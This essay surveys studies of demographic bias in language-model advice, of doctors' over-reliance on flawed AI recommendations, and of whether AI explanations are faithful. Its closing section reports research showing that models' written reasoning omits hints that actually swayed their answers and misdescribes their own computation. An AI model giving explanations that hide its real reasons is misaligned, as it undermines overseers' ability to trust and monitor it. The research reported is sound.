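Salinas and colleagues mention two other studies in which models favoured minorities, one by Gaebler and colleagues on hiring and one by Tamkin and colleagues on a wide range of decisions. Veldanda and colleagues asked several models, though not GPT-4, to match résumés to job categories. They found no bias by race or sex, but some by pregnancy and political affiliation.

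Some of the medical results are also reassuring. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* (Ito, Kadomatsu and colleagues, 2023) examined diagnosis and triage. A systematic review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025), reports that the study found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy between racial and ethnic groups. The review also includes the imaging gap that Zack and colleagues found, as well as two studies of written text. Hanna and colleagues found no significant racial differences in the tone of health-related text written by ChatGPT, but Amin and colleagues found that GPT-4 simplified radiology reports to different reading levels depending on the racial context. The Amin finding is relevant when people use the model to draft text rather than to recommend a decision.

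Pain treatment is a demanding test because human bias in it is well documented, and a model trained on text from that system might repeat it. Minority patients in the United States get less pain relief than White patients, and in one study half of a sample of White medical students and residents held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes an earlier audit in which a different Young and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 40 real hospital cases in every combination of race and sex. Neither trait influenced the pain ratings or the opioid recommendations. But the audit did not measure random variation in the models' answers, so it is unclear what size of gap it could have detected.

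In November 2026, they ran a more thorough audit of their own. It covered 17 models, most of them small or inexpensive and including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, in 24 configurations (each a model at one setting). They used six cases that they had prepared with the help of a language model and, for most configurations, another 50 written by a clinical expert. They gave the patient's race and sex either as a label or through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. On the expert's cases, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points on a scale of 0 to 10. When they corrected only within each configuration, six differences remained significant, all of them higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients.

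These results rule out a large gap in pain ratings, at least for these models and cases. The evidence on opioids is weaker. On the expert's cases, most differences in how often a model offered an opioid were shown to be smaller than five points, but the least certain comparison could not rule out a gap of about 16 points. For some models, the audit could therefore have missed a gap about as large as the nine-point imaging gap in GPT-4.

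### Why the results differ

One reason results differ is that tests use different cues, such as names or explicit labels, to indicate a person's group. According to Young and Matthews, Tonneau and colleagues tried different cues for the same groups in 14.8 million prompts and found that the size and even the direction of the apparent bias depended on the cue. An explicit label may prompt a model to avoid showing bias in a way that a name does not. Dialect can also be a cue, and other researchers have found that models make covertly racist decisions based on dialect alone.

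Names can distort these tests because each has associations besides race. In Young and Matthews's data, Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men. Nearly all of this difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker, and it almost vanished when the other groups were compared with Todd Walsh instead. An auditor who had used only Greg Baker could have mistaken the effect of one name for a bias against White men.

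The information in a case also affects whether a test can detect unequal treatment. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain score. Two of the four models copied that score every time, and the other two usually did, so no group difference could appear. They removed the score before running the main tests. The market value in the bicycle prompt probably had a similar effect. An audit that includes such a number in every case can find no unequal treatment, but that result is weak evidence about cases without one.

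The form of the answer may also affect whether a test finds unequal treatment. Salinas and colleagues explain some earlier null results by suggesting that a yes-or-no question may hide a difference that a dollar amount would reveal. Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the applicant's name in a test of hiring, lending and medical triage, which Young and Matthews summarise. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and switching between rating applicants and ranking them had effects about as large as the demographic ones.

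Refusals can also make it harder to compare models for bias. In *Unmasking and Quantifying Racial Bias of Large Language Models*, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict patients' costs and time in hospital. GPT-4's cost predictions were more balanced across races than GPT-3.5's, although its hospitalisation predictions showed a similar trend to GPT-3.5's. But GPT-4 gave no definite answer on cost 29% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-3.5, and none on hospitalisation 38% of the time, compared with 19%. Some of the improvement in fairness may therefore come from GPT-4 giving fewer definite answers, and a doctor who kept pressing for one could still find a racial gap.

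Many researchers report how often an answer changes when the trait changes, but not how often it changes when the same prompt is rerun. In an earlier study, Young and Matthews swapped the patient's sex in emergency triage cases and found that between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers changed, depending on the model. Bellibatlu and colleagues, whose work they cite, reran identical prompts on six models and found that between 2.5% and 23.7% of answers changed. The 9.9% could therefore be entirely random variation. The 43.8% is well above even the highest rerun rate, so it probably reflects some response to sex, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

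The choice of model may matter more to a hospital or an agency than any of these differences. In the pain audit, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose for the same White man ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. Young and Matthews recommend testing each model in the configuration that an organisation uses. Their commercial model runs cost less than $15, so cost is a weak reason not to test.

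### Whether newer models do better

In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated their GPT-4o test on GPT-5, using 500 of their emergency cases with 32 labels and an unlabelled control. They found no improvement over GPT-4o, and GPT-5 seemed worse on several measures. It recommended mental health screening in every case for several LGBTQIA+ labels, whereas GPT-4o had done so in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups. Instructions in the prompt may help. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* notes that in the team's larger study, prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases.

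Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated another of the tests that Zack and colleagues had run on GPT-4. In this test, a model generates patients with a given disease, and researchers compare them with real patients. In the original test, 97% of the patients GPT-4 generated with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, were Black. Docking, Li and colleagues generated 36,000 patients with DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, two reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before answering). They counted a condition as misrepresented if a model's share of at least one racial group differed from the real share by more than 20 percentage points.

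| Model | Conditions misrepresented by race | Conditions misrepresented by sex | Median excess of Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 15 points |
| o3-mini | 14 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 44 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 31 points |

This is weaker evidence about advice than it looks. If 60% of people with a disease are women and a model describes a typical patient 1,000 times, it might reasonably describe a woman every time, which would count as an excess of 40 percentage points. Docking and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be producing typical patients instead of a representative sample. They also took the GPT-4 figures from the earlier publication instead of rerunning the model. The skew is still a concern when doctors use such a model to write training cases, because students who see only Black women with sarcoidosis may miss the disease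 in other patients.

Facial appearance has no place in hiring, but newer models were more sensitive to it than GPT-4o in one set of experiments. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (2026) describes these experiments, in which models judged competence from faces. GPT-4o made the choice that the human stereotype predicts in 88% of 600 trials, compared with 94% for GPT-5 and 96% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. When the faces differed least, the figures were 70%, 84% and 87%.

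The problem also appears in Chinese models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) covers three and reports gaps that varied by model and task. Qwen suggested transferring uninsured patients more often and rated women's need for pain medication lower. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reported gaps between combinations of sex and race in emergency triage. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) collected 300,000 answers from six models that run on a user's own hardware. When filling a blank in a sentence with a first name, the models more often chose names that were whiter, older and more popular, but also less stereotypically male. This shows that the associations exist, but filling a blank is very different from deciding on an application, so it does not show that they affect anyone.

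The pain audit, by contrast, found almost no unequal treatment, and the newest model it tested came out in October 2026. This is compatible with the other results, because the widest gaps in GPT-4o and GPT-5 came from labels such as homelessness and sexual orientation, on a question about mental health, while the pain audit tested only race and sex. Young and Matthews cite another triage audit in which psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, but race, language and insurance did not. These audits don't show that race no longer matters, because none of these researchers repeated the GPT-4 imaging test on a current model, and none of the audits cover GPT-6.

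### From unequal advice to unequal decisions

An audit of the model alone measures advice, and the affected person feels only the decision. A simple formula connects the two. Suppose decision-makers adopt the model's recommendation in a share a of cases, regardless of the person's race or sex, and use their own judgment in the rest. Then:

gap in decisions = a × (gap in advice) + (1 − a) × (decision-makers' own gap)

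If doctors with no bias of their own adopt the advice 60% of the time, a nine-point gap in imaging advice becomes a 5.4-point gap in scans. If doctors have a 15-point gap and the model has none, the same rate of adoption cuts the gap to six points. So a model with some bias could still make decisions fairer if it is less biased than the people it advises. These calculations assume that doctors follow advice equally often for every group, which may well be wrong. If they accept a recommendation more readily when it fits what they already expect of a group, even equal advice can lead to unequal decisions.

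*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested for unequal treatment by race and sex among 50 US-licensed physicians. Each physician was randomly assigned a video of either a white man or a Black woman describing chest pain after a walk. Both actors used the same script. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions, saw advice from GPT-4 and could then change their answers. For two questions, everyone saw the same prepared response, and for the other two, they typed their own queries into ChatGPT.

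| Patient in the video | Correct before advice | Correct after advice | Share of errors corrected (net) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man (25 physicians) | 47% | 65% | about 34% |
| Black woman (25 physicians) | 63% | 80% | about 47% |

Both groups improved by about 18 points, and the gap between them narrowed only slightly, from 16 points to 15. The advice helped most with deciding where to send the patient. Only 12% of physicians had initially chosen the right answer, immediate referral to the emergency department. Goh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's advice improved accuracy without introducing or worsening bias.

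The physicians did better with the Black woman from the start, the reverse of what an earlier study with the same videos found. Goh and colleagues could not explain this, but they suggest the physicians may have been more careful because a researcher was watching. Since the actors differed in both race and sex, the experiment can't separate the effects of race and sex.

Whether the gap widened also depends on how it is measured. Both groups gained the same number of points, but the physicians who saw the Black woman started with higher scores, so they corrected a larger share of their mistakes, as the last column shows. With 25 physicians per group and four questions each, that difference could easily be chance, but so few answers could also hide a real difference in how people use advice. No group reviewed the questions a second time without GPT-4, so some of the improvement may have come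 from thinking again.

The more serious limitation is that GPT-4's advice did not vary with the patient. The prepared responses were identical by design, and when Goh and colleagues repeatedly queried GPT-4 with different patient descriptions, its suggestions stayed much the same whatever the stated race or sex. (By May 2024 the same prompts sometimes produced a less urgent recommendation.) The gap in advice in the formula was therefore close to zero, so the experiment shows how physicians respond to equal advice about a single case of chest pain. It can't show whether they would have noticed if GPT-4 had recommended the emergency department for the man and a stress test later in the week for the woman. Each physician saw only one of the two patients and would have had to recognise the advice as wrong on medical grounds alone.

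## Experiments on whether professionals catch wrong advice

In early trials, doctors consulted GPT-4 on cases that it mostly handled well, so the results show more about under-reliance than over-reliance. Later experimenters planted errors in the advice.

### Good advice that doctors left unused

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US-licensed physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. All the physicians could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. For each case, a physician named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which physicians had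 used GPT-4 scored the whole answer.

Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences compatible with the data) from −4 to 8. The true effect could therefore be a modest benefit or a small harm. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same cases themselves, its median score was 92%. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access (interval 2 to 30).

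The 16-point gap does not measure how much good advice the physicians rejected, because they may never have received the same advice the researchers did. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts and submitted each case together with its questions. The physicians had no training in prompting and typed what they liked, and 16 of the 25 with access had used ChatGPT less than once a month, if at all. Goh and colleagues suggest that training in prompting, or ready-made prompts built into hospital software, might close the gap, but neither was part of the trial.

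A later trial with a newer model helps to distinguish advice that professionals rejected from advice they never received. In *First, do NOHARM*, a study they extended in 2026, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 experienced US physicians to write plans for six patients each. The cases came from questions that generalists had sent to specialists. Each physician handled two cases with conventional resources, two with a chat window to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but their plans were still worse than those the leading models produced alone.

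The chat transcripts help to explain the gap. Many appropriate recommendations appeared in GPT-5.4's replies but not in the physician's plan. If the physicians had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's replies to them. Some of the omissions may have been deliberate. The scoring rewarded complete plans, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that generalists may not see all the counselling and follow-up on the list as their job. The physicians who used a chat window also sent only 1.8 messages per case on average.

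Distrust may play a part too. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that about three quarters of studies of algorithm aversion have found it, most strongly among highly trained experts. A correct alert doesn't help if the clinician dismisses it. General distrust would also protect doctors from bad advice, but the experiments with planted errors suggest that doctors lack this protection.

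### Treatment decisions

GPT-4 did help in the same team's trial on treatment, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). The researchers gave 92 physicians five cases with open questions about what to do next, for example after a scan unexpectedly shows a lump in the lung. The physicians received the information in stages and could not change earlier answers.

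Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it 35.7%. The raw difference is 7.3 points, and the published estimate of 6.5 (interval 2.7 to 10.2) allows for differences between physicians and between cases. GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it. (The article splits the 375 completed cases into 176 and 199 in its text but 178 and 197 in its table, which is too small a discrepancy to affect the result.)

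These low scores do not mean poor care. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the article, explains that the experts made the scoring lists as thorough as they could, so 40% is neither a pass nor a fail. Graders gave credit for every appropriate action and deducted nothing for wrong ones. A physician who copied five sensible steps and one dangerous step from GPT-4 would therefore have scored the same as one who wrote down only the five sensible steps.

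This kind of scoring favours long answers, which language models tend to write. When the researchers adjusted for length, the advantage fell from 6.5 points to 3.7 (interval 0.7 to 6.7). The physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, and adjusting for time alone reduced the advantage to 5.4 points.

The researchers rated possible harm separately, and the ratings are fairly reassuring. About 7.7% of the responses written with GPT-4 could have led to severe harm, compared with 7.5% of those written without it. Slightly more of the GPT-4 responses had a high likelihood of harm (4.2% against 2.9%), but that is only about seven responses against six. Fewer had a medium likelihood of harm (8.5% against 11.4%).

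It is not clear why GPT-4 helped in this trial and not in the one on diagnosis. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, suggests differences in the task, the available information, the scoring or the way physicians interacted with the model. Some questions in the treatment trial were about diagnosis, and the estimated gain on those was 12.1 points, about twice the gain on treatment questions, so the idea that GPT-4 is useful only for treatment doesn't explain the results well. The scoring seems a more likely explanation, since GPT-4 can easily supply more items for an open list.

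### Errors planted in half the cases

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues decided in advance where the advice would contain mistakes, whereas both trials above relied on mistakes GPT-4 made on its own. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

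Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to use a GPT-4o recommendation on each, along with conventional reference sources. Twenty-two physicians received the recommendations exactly as GPT-4o had produced them. For the other 22, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the reasoning in each answer, including the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them and the next steps. They also recorded whether the physician's top diagnosis was correct.

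The last two columns of the table are calculations from these results.

| Measure | Sound advice in all six cases | Errors in three of six | Gap | Implied loss on flawed cases | Average loss if 5% of advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy (reasoning score) | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 23.2 points | 1.2 points |
| Top-choice accuracy | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 28.8 points | 1.4 points |

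The calculation assumes that the planted errors explain the whole gap and that the physicians did equally well in both groups wherever the advice was sound. Half of the second group's recommendations were flawed, so a loss of L points on the flawed cases lowers that group's average by L/2. For top-choice accuracy:

90.5 − L/2 = 76.1, so L = 28.8

The physicians' top choice was therefore correct about 62% of the time on the flawed cases, instead of 90.5%. The researchers' estimates of the loss, adjusted for other differences, are larger, at 14.0 points for diagnostic accuracy (interval 8.3 to 19.7) and 18.3 points for top-choice accuracy (10.0 to 26.6). Doubling the top-choice estimate gives a loss of about 37 points on the flawed cases.

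Outside an experiment, doctors would be unlikely to keep using a tool that was wrong half the time. The average loss at any other error rate is that rate multiplied by L. If 5% of the recommendations were wrong, the loss would be 0.05 × 28.8 = 1.4 points, or about 14 more wrong top choices per 1,000 patients than with flawless advice. The adjusted figure gives about 18 more. All of these additional errors would be among the 50 patients whose doctors saw a wrong recommendation, so a small average loss can hide a large loss for a few patients.

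This projection also assumes that a wrong recommendation does as much damage when errors are rare as when they are common. Rare errors may do more damage each, because people may check less carefully. OpenAI predicted in 2023 that users would check less as a model became more reliable, and a physician who has seen 19 good recommendations in a row may barely read the twentieth. The loss per error could also be smaller than 29 points. Physicians who noticed one planted error may have begun to distrust the sound recommendations too, and mistakes on those cases would explain some of the gap.

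The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether GPT-4o's advice did more good than harm overall. Physicians' top-choice accuracy was 90.5% when the advice was right and 61.7% when it was wrong, so if a fraction e of the advice is wrong, their average accuracy is 90.5 − 28.8e percent. If the same physicians would have been right 80% of the time on their own, the advice would help on average until about 36% of it was wrong. If they would have been right 89% of the time, it would stop helping at about 5%. Both baselines are invented for illustration.

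For the same reason, over-reliance accounts for only part of the 29-point gap. A physician who gives the wrong diagnosis after reading a flawed recommendation may have abandoned a correct answer, which is over-reliance, or may not have known the answer and needed a sound recommendation to get it right. The comparison group had sound recommendations, so both kinds of error widen the gap. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats findings from trials that lack the comparison needed for an inference as signals for further research. That seems the right way to treat the size of the effect here, but the trial still gives good reason to doubt that training alone is a sufficient safeguard.

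### Errors that doctors would have made anyway

A Spanish experiment came closer to separating the two failures. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the others, it ran without showing the doctors its suggestions, so the researchers could check how often doctors' diagnoses matched a wrong suggestion they had not seen.

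Doctors agreed with the assistant's wrong suggestion 38.8% of the time when they could not see it and 55.8% of the time when they could. Much of the 55.8% came from doctors and the model making the same mistake independently, so the 17-point difference is a better estimate of the assistant's influence than the total. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight protective effect to a much larger harmful one.

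The test used errors the assistant made on its own rather than planted ones, which makes it more realistic. It also makes the doctor and the model more likely to make the same mistake, since both can mistake a rare disease for a common one that looks similar.

Overall, the doctors did better with the assistant. They included the correct diagnosis among their three choices in 74.6% of consultations, up from 62.3%. Their first choice was correct in 57.0%, up from 47.8%, but that gain could be due to chance. The benefit would probably be smaller in everyday practice, because the researchers chose hard cases and barred the doctors from looking anything up. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

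### A traffic light for doubtful advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group first saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, meant to set realistic expectations, and then saw an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green signal with each recommendation. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging the judgments of three language models from different families.

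According to the trial's abstract, physicians who received the warnings scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole improvement came from the three flawed cases, they scored about 15 points higher on each of those cases. That would equal a substantial part of the 23-point drop that flawed advice appeared to cause in the GPT-4o trial, although the two trials involved different physicians and models.

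The warning helped physicians catch more errors, which suggests that people using a newer model still miss errors they are capable of catching. The result doesn't show whether physicians over-rely on ChatGPT-5.1 more or less than on GPT-4o, because everyone in the follow-up received flawed advice and there was no comparison group with sound advice. It also doesn't show how often ChatGPT-5.1 makes such errors, since the researchers wrote them.

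As a remedy, the traffic light has an advantage over general advice to be careful. It directs a busy doctor's attention to the recommendations that most need it. But the physicians received the benchmark figure and the signals together, so it is impossible to tell which of them helped. A false warning could also lead a doctor to reject good advice, and the overall gain does not reveal how often that happened. (Other researchers have tried changing the format of the model's explanations.)

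A more basic problem is that the three models that check ChatGPT's answer may miss its natural errors. They may easily spot an error that a researcher planted, because it is foreign to them. But a natural error may come from a gap in the medical writing that all the models learned from, and then the light could be green despite the error. Wu and colleagues found some evidence that models' natural errors differ enough for cross-checking to work. Final plans scored 2.6 points higher when one company's model reviewed another's output than when a model reviewed its own. The gain also depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer, and some combinations did worse than a single model.

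### Consultants and a misleading spreadsheet

Management consultants made more mistakes with GPT-4 than without it on a task chosen because the model does it badly. Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran this experiment in 2023 with Boston Consulting Group and 758 of its consultants, and described it in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). Unlike the trial in Pakistan, it included a group without AI.

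The researchers asked 373 of the consultants to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The consultants received a spreadsheet that looked complete and notes from interviews with company insiders. Details in the interviews changed how to read the figures, and anyone who missed them would pick the wrong brand. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when given the same instructions and files. The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and videos and documents on how to use it effectively. Good performance could affect the consultants' bonuses.

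| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Coherence of the argument (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 with guidance on using it | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The share of wrong recommendations almost doubled with GPT-4, from 15.5% to 29.4%, and reached 40% when consultants also received the guidance. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it is too early to conclude that the guidance increased errors, but it clearly did not make the consultants better at noticing the trap. The guidance may have led to more errors by making consultants quicker to hand the work over to GPT-4, which would fit their shorter times, but the experiment did not test this.

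The ratings in the last column come from graders who did not know which recommendation was correct and judged only how clear, persuasive and well supported the argument was. They gave higher ratings to the consultants with GPT-4, even when the comparison included only wrong recommendations. A manager who reads the memo and not the interviews would therefore find a wrong answer more convincing if GPT-4 had helped to write it.

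The consultants' losses come from a single task, which the researchers chose after tests showed that GPT-4 would struggle with it. On 18 product-development tasks that suited GPT-4, other consultants using it worked about 25% faster, finished about 12% more of the tasks and produced work that graders rated about 30% higher. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this uneven pattern a jagged frontier, because the model can do well on one task and badly on another that looks equally hard to a person. Current models may well solve the brand problem, but their users would still have trouble telling which tasks the new models do badly.

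### Draft replies to patients

Some hospitals use software to draft replies to patients' messages, and a doctor reads each draft alongside the patient's question before sending it. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care doctors such drafts, some with factual errors or potentially harmful omissions.

Doctors missed on average about two thirds of the erroneous drafts written by a language model, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. A summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 participants failed to correct the errors adequately. The model was not necessarily GPT-4.

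In the hypothetical agency described earlier, caseworkers alone got 12 decisions in 100 wrong, and the model's recommendations were wrong in 20. If reviewers caught one in three of the model's errors, as these doctors did, about 13 wrong decisions would get through, slightly more than the 12 without the tool. Caseworkers may be better or worse at catching errors than doctors answering messages, but an agency that expects its reviewers to catch most errors is assuming they will do better than these doctors did.

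Fluent text probably makes mistakes harder to catch. A doctor has to think about what the patient needs to know when writing a reply from scratch. When editing a draft, the doctor can skip that step and approve the text because nothing in it looks wrong, even if it leaves out something the patient needs.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Professionals can also postpone a decision. A doctor can order another test or refer the patient, and a caseworker can ask for more documents. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, examined how access to AI affects this kind of restraint. In five experiments, 3,132 people faced six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them.

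The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would get them wrong. It answered almost every question incorrectly. In some experiments, participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|
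| 1a: live model, no money at stake | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: prepared wrong answers, no money | 44% | 3% |
| 2: no money | 17% | 1% |
| 2: money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no money | 32% | 2% |
| 3: money at stake, with reminders | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice appears automatically, no money | 35% | 1% |
| 4: advice appears automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

Access to AI also made people more confident while making their answers worse. In the second experiment, with no money at stake, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Putting money at stake helped a little. When people could lose money, they consulted the AI less often, and those with access to it gave more correct answers. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but they found no sign of this.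 Money had a modest effect and access to AI had a large one, and neither effect depended noticeably on the other.

The fourth experiment is the most relevant to organisations that build a model into their software. The advice appeared next to the question without anyone asking for it, and people still almost entirely stopped declining to answer. An agency therefore cannot assume that staff will disregard advice they didn't request.

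Participants who expected the AI to be right had a sensible reason to accept its answers, since such systems are often right on other questions. The expectation was mistaken here, but it could still explain the results. The researchers rule out trust in a reliable tool because the tool was unreliable, which overlooks what participants expected of it. The experiments do show that people can accept a worthless answer on the screen when they would otherwise have said "I don't know". Stronger models would mislead people less often on these questions. GPT-5.5, for example, answered many of them correctly, but not the hardest.

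The participants were not professionals and were not deciding about anyone else. The effect could be much smaller for professionals, since a doctor has far more reason to hold back than someone who may lose 10 cents over a film. It is still worrying alongside the kidney experiments, in which GPT-4o hardly ever chose to flip a coin between two patients. If the model's answers seldom show that a case is too close to call, and also make users less inclined to say so, the final decision may not reflect any doubt.

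### How often current models give harmful advice

The harm from over-reliance depends on how often the advice is bad. The NOHARM benchmark, which Wu and colleagues built alongside their trial with physicians, gives the most detailed estimate for current medical advice. Its 100 basic cases come from questions that doctors at Stanford sent to specialists in 2023 and 2024. The researchers altered the details so that nobody could identify the patients. They also made ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the right advice.

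For every case, three physicians rated a long list of actions from 1 to 9, according to whether the expected benefit outweighed the harm. Omitting a highly rated action counts as an error of omission, and recommending a low-rated one counts as an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians agreed that it was. Software based on other language models then compared each system's advice with the ratings, and its judgments matched those of physicians about as closely as physicians' judgments matched one another.

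Following advice from 20 recent language models and four specialised medical tools could lead to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The medical tools, which search clinical literature before answering, had the lowest rates. Doing nothing could lead to severe harm in 37% of the cases. Even the worst system was therefore safer than no care, but without these systems, patients would usually see a doctor.

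These percentages describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice exactly and added nothing, not how often patients were injured. The grading software often counted a step as missing when the advice implied it without stating it. The cases were also puzzling enough that a doctor had asked a specialist, so routine questions may produce fewer errors. But every model did worse when irrelevant details of a case changed, and real records contain many such details.

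The formula from the trial in Pakistan may not apply to these error rates, because the trial measured the effect of errors in diagnostic recommendations, while more than 80% of the severe errors in the benchmark were omissions from a plan of care. Under the formula, doctors would lose less than one point of accuracy at an error rate of 2.9% and about seven points at 24.6%. Omissions may be harder to catch. A doctor can see a wrong drug on the screen and question it, but has to think of a missing blood test without help, and a tidy, confidently worded plan gives little reason to look for one.

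## Experiments on explanations and disclosure

A doctor who gets advice from GPT-4 usually can't tell what produced it, how likely it is to be right, or whether the same question will get the same answer next month. An explanation ought to help, and GPT-4 readily writes one. Researchers have tested whether such explanations are true and whether they help doctors reject bad advice. They have also studied patients, who may not know that a model was involved.

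### Changes in GPT-4's answers

In the chest pain experiment, GPT-4 correctly advised sending the patient to the emergency department, and Goh and colleagues kept getting that advice when they repeated the prompts up to August 2023. When they tried again in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead.

Before seeing any advice, 62% of the physicians had wrongly chosen the stress test. The 2023 advice contradicted that choice, but the May 2024 advice would sometimes have confirmed it.

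Goh and colleagues don't report how often the advice changed or which version of the model gave it. OpenAI had released newer versions in the meantime, so the cause may have been a new model rather than a change to the old one. A doctor using the same chat window would have had trouble telling which had happened. An organisation that wants a record of the advice therefore has to save the answer, along with the date and the version.

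Answers can also vary between runs of the same version. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, gave seven models the admission records of 158 patients with rare blood diseases. They asked each model five times per patient for the ten most likely diagnoses. GPT-4o's lists varied the most, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.152. This measure divides the number of diagnoses that two lists share by the number that appear in either:

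similarity = shared diagnoses / all different diagnoses in the two lists

GPT-4o's score is between the similarity of two lists of ten that share two diagnoses (2/18, or 0.11) and that of two lists that share three (3/17, or 0.18). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most stable of the seven models and also more accurate than GPT-4o, so greater accuracy didn't require more variation. Rare diseases probably exaggerate the problem, since many of them look about equally likely on admission. Lists for a common complaint should vary less.

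### Stated reasons and real ones

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually led to the answer. GPT-4's explanations may not be faithful, because the model generates them like any other text. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with simple arithmetic. Researchers traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that it relied partly on something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, probably because people usually explain addition that way.

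Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. Because the answer continues this text, the reasoning can influence it, but it can still leave out whatever mattered most. Researchers test for such omissions by planting a hint:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
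3. They select the questions on which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. They count how many of the explanations for those answers mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues gave the first prominent demonstration of such omissions in 2023, using a subtle hint. They arranged the answer options in a series of example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on the next question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The explanations gave detailed reasons for the wrong option and never mentioned the pattern.

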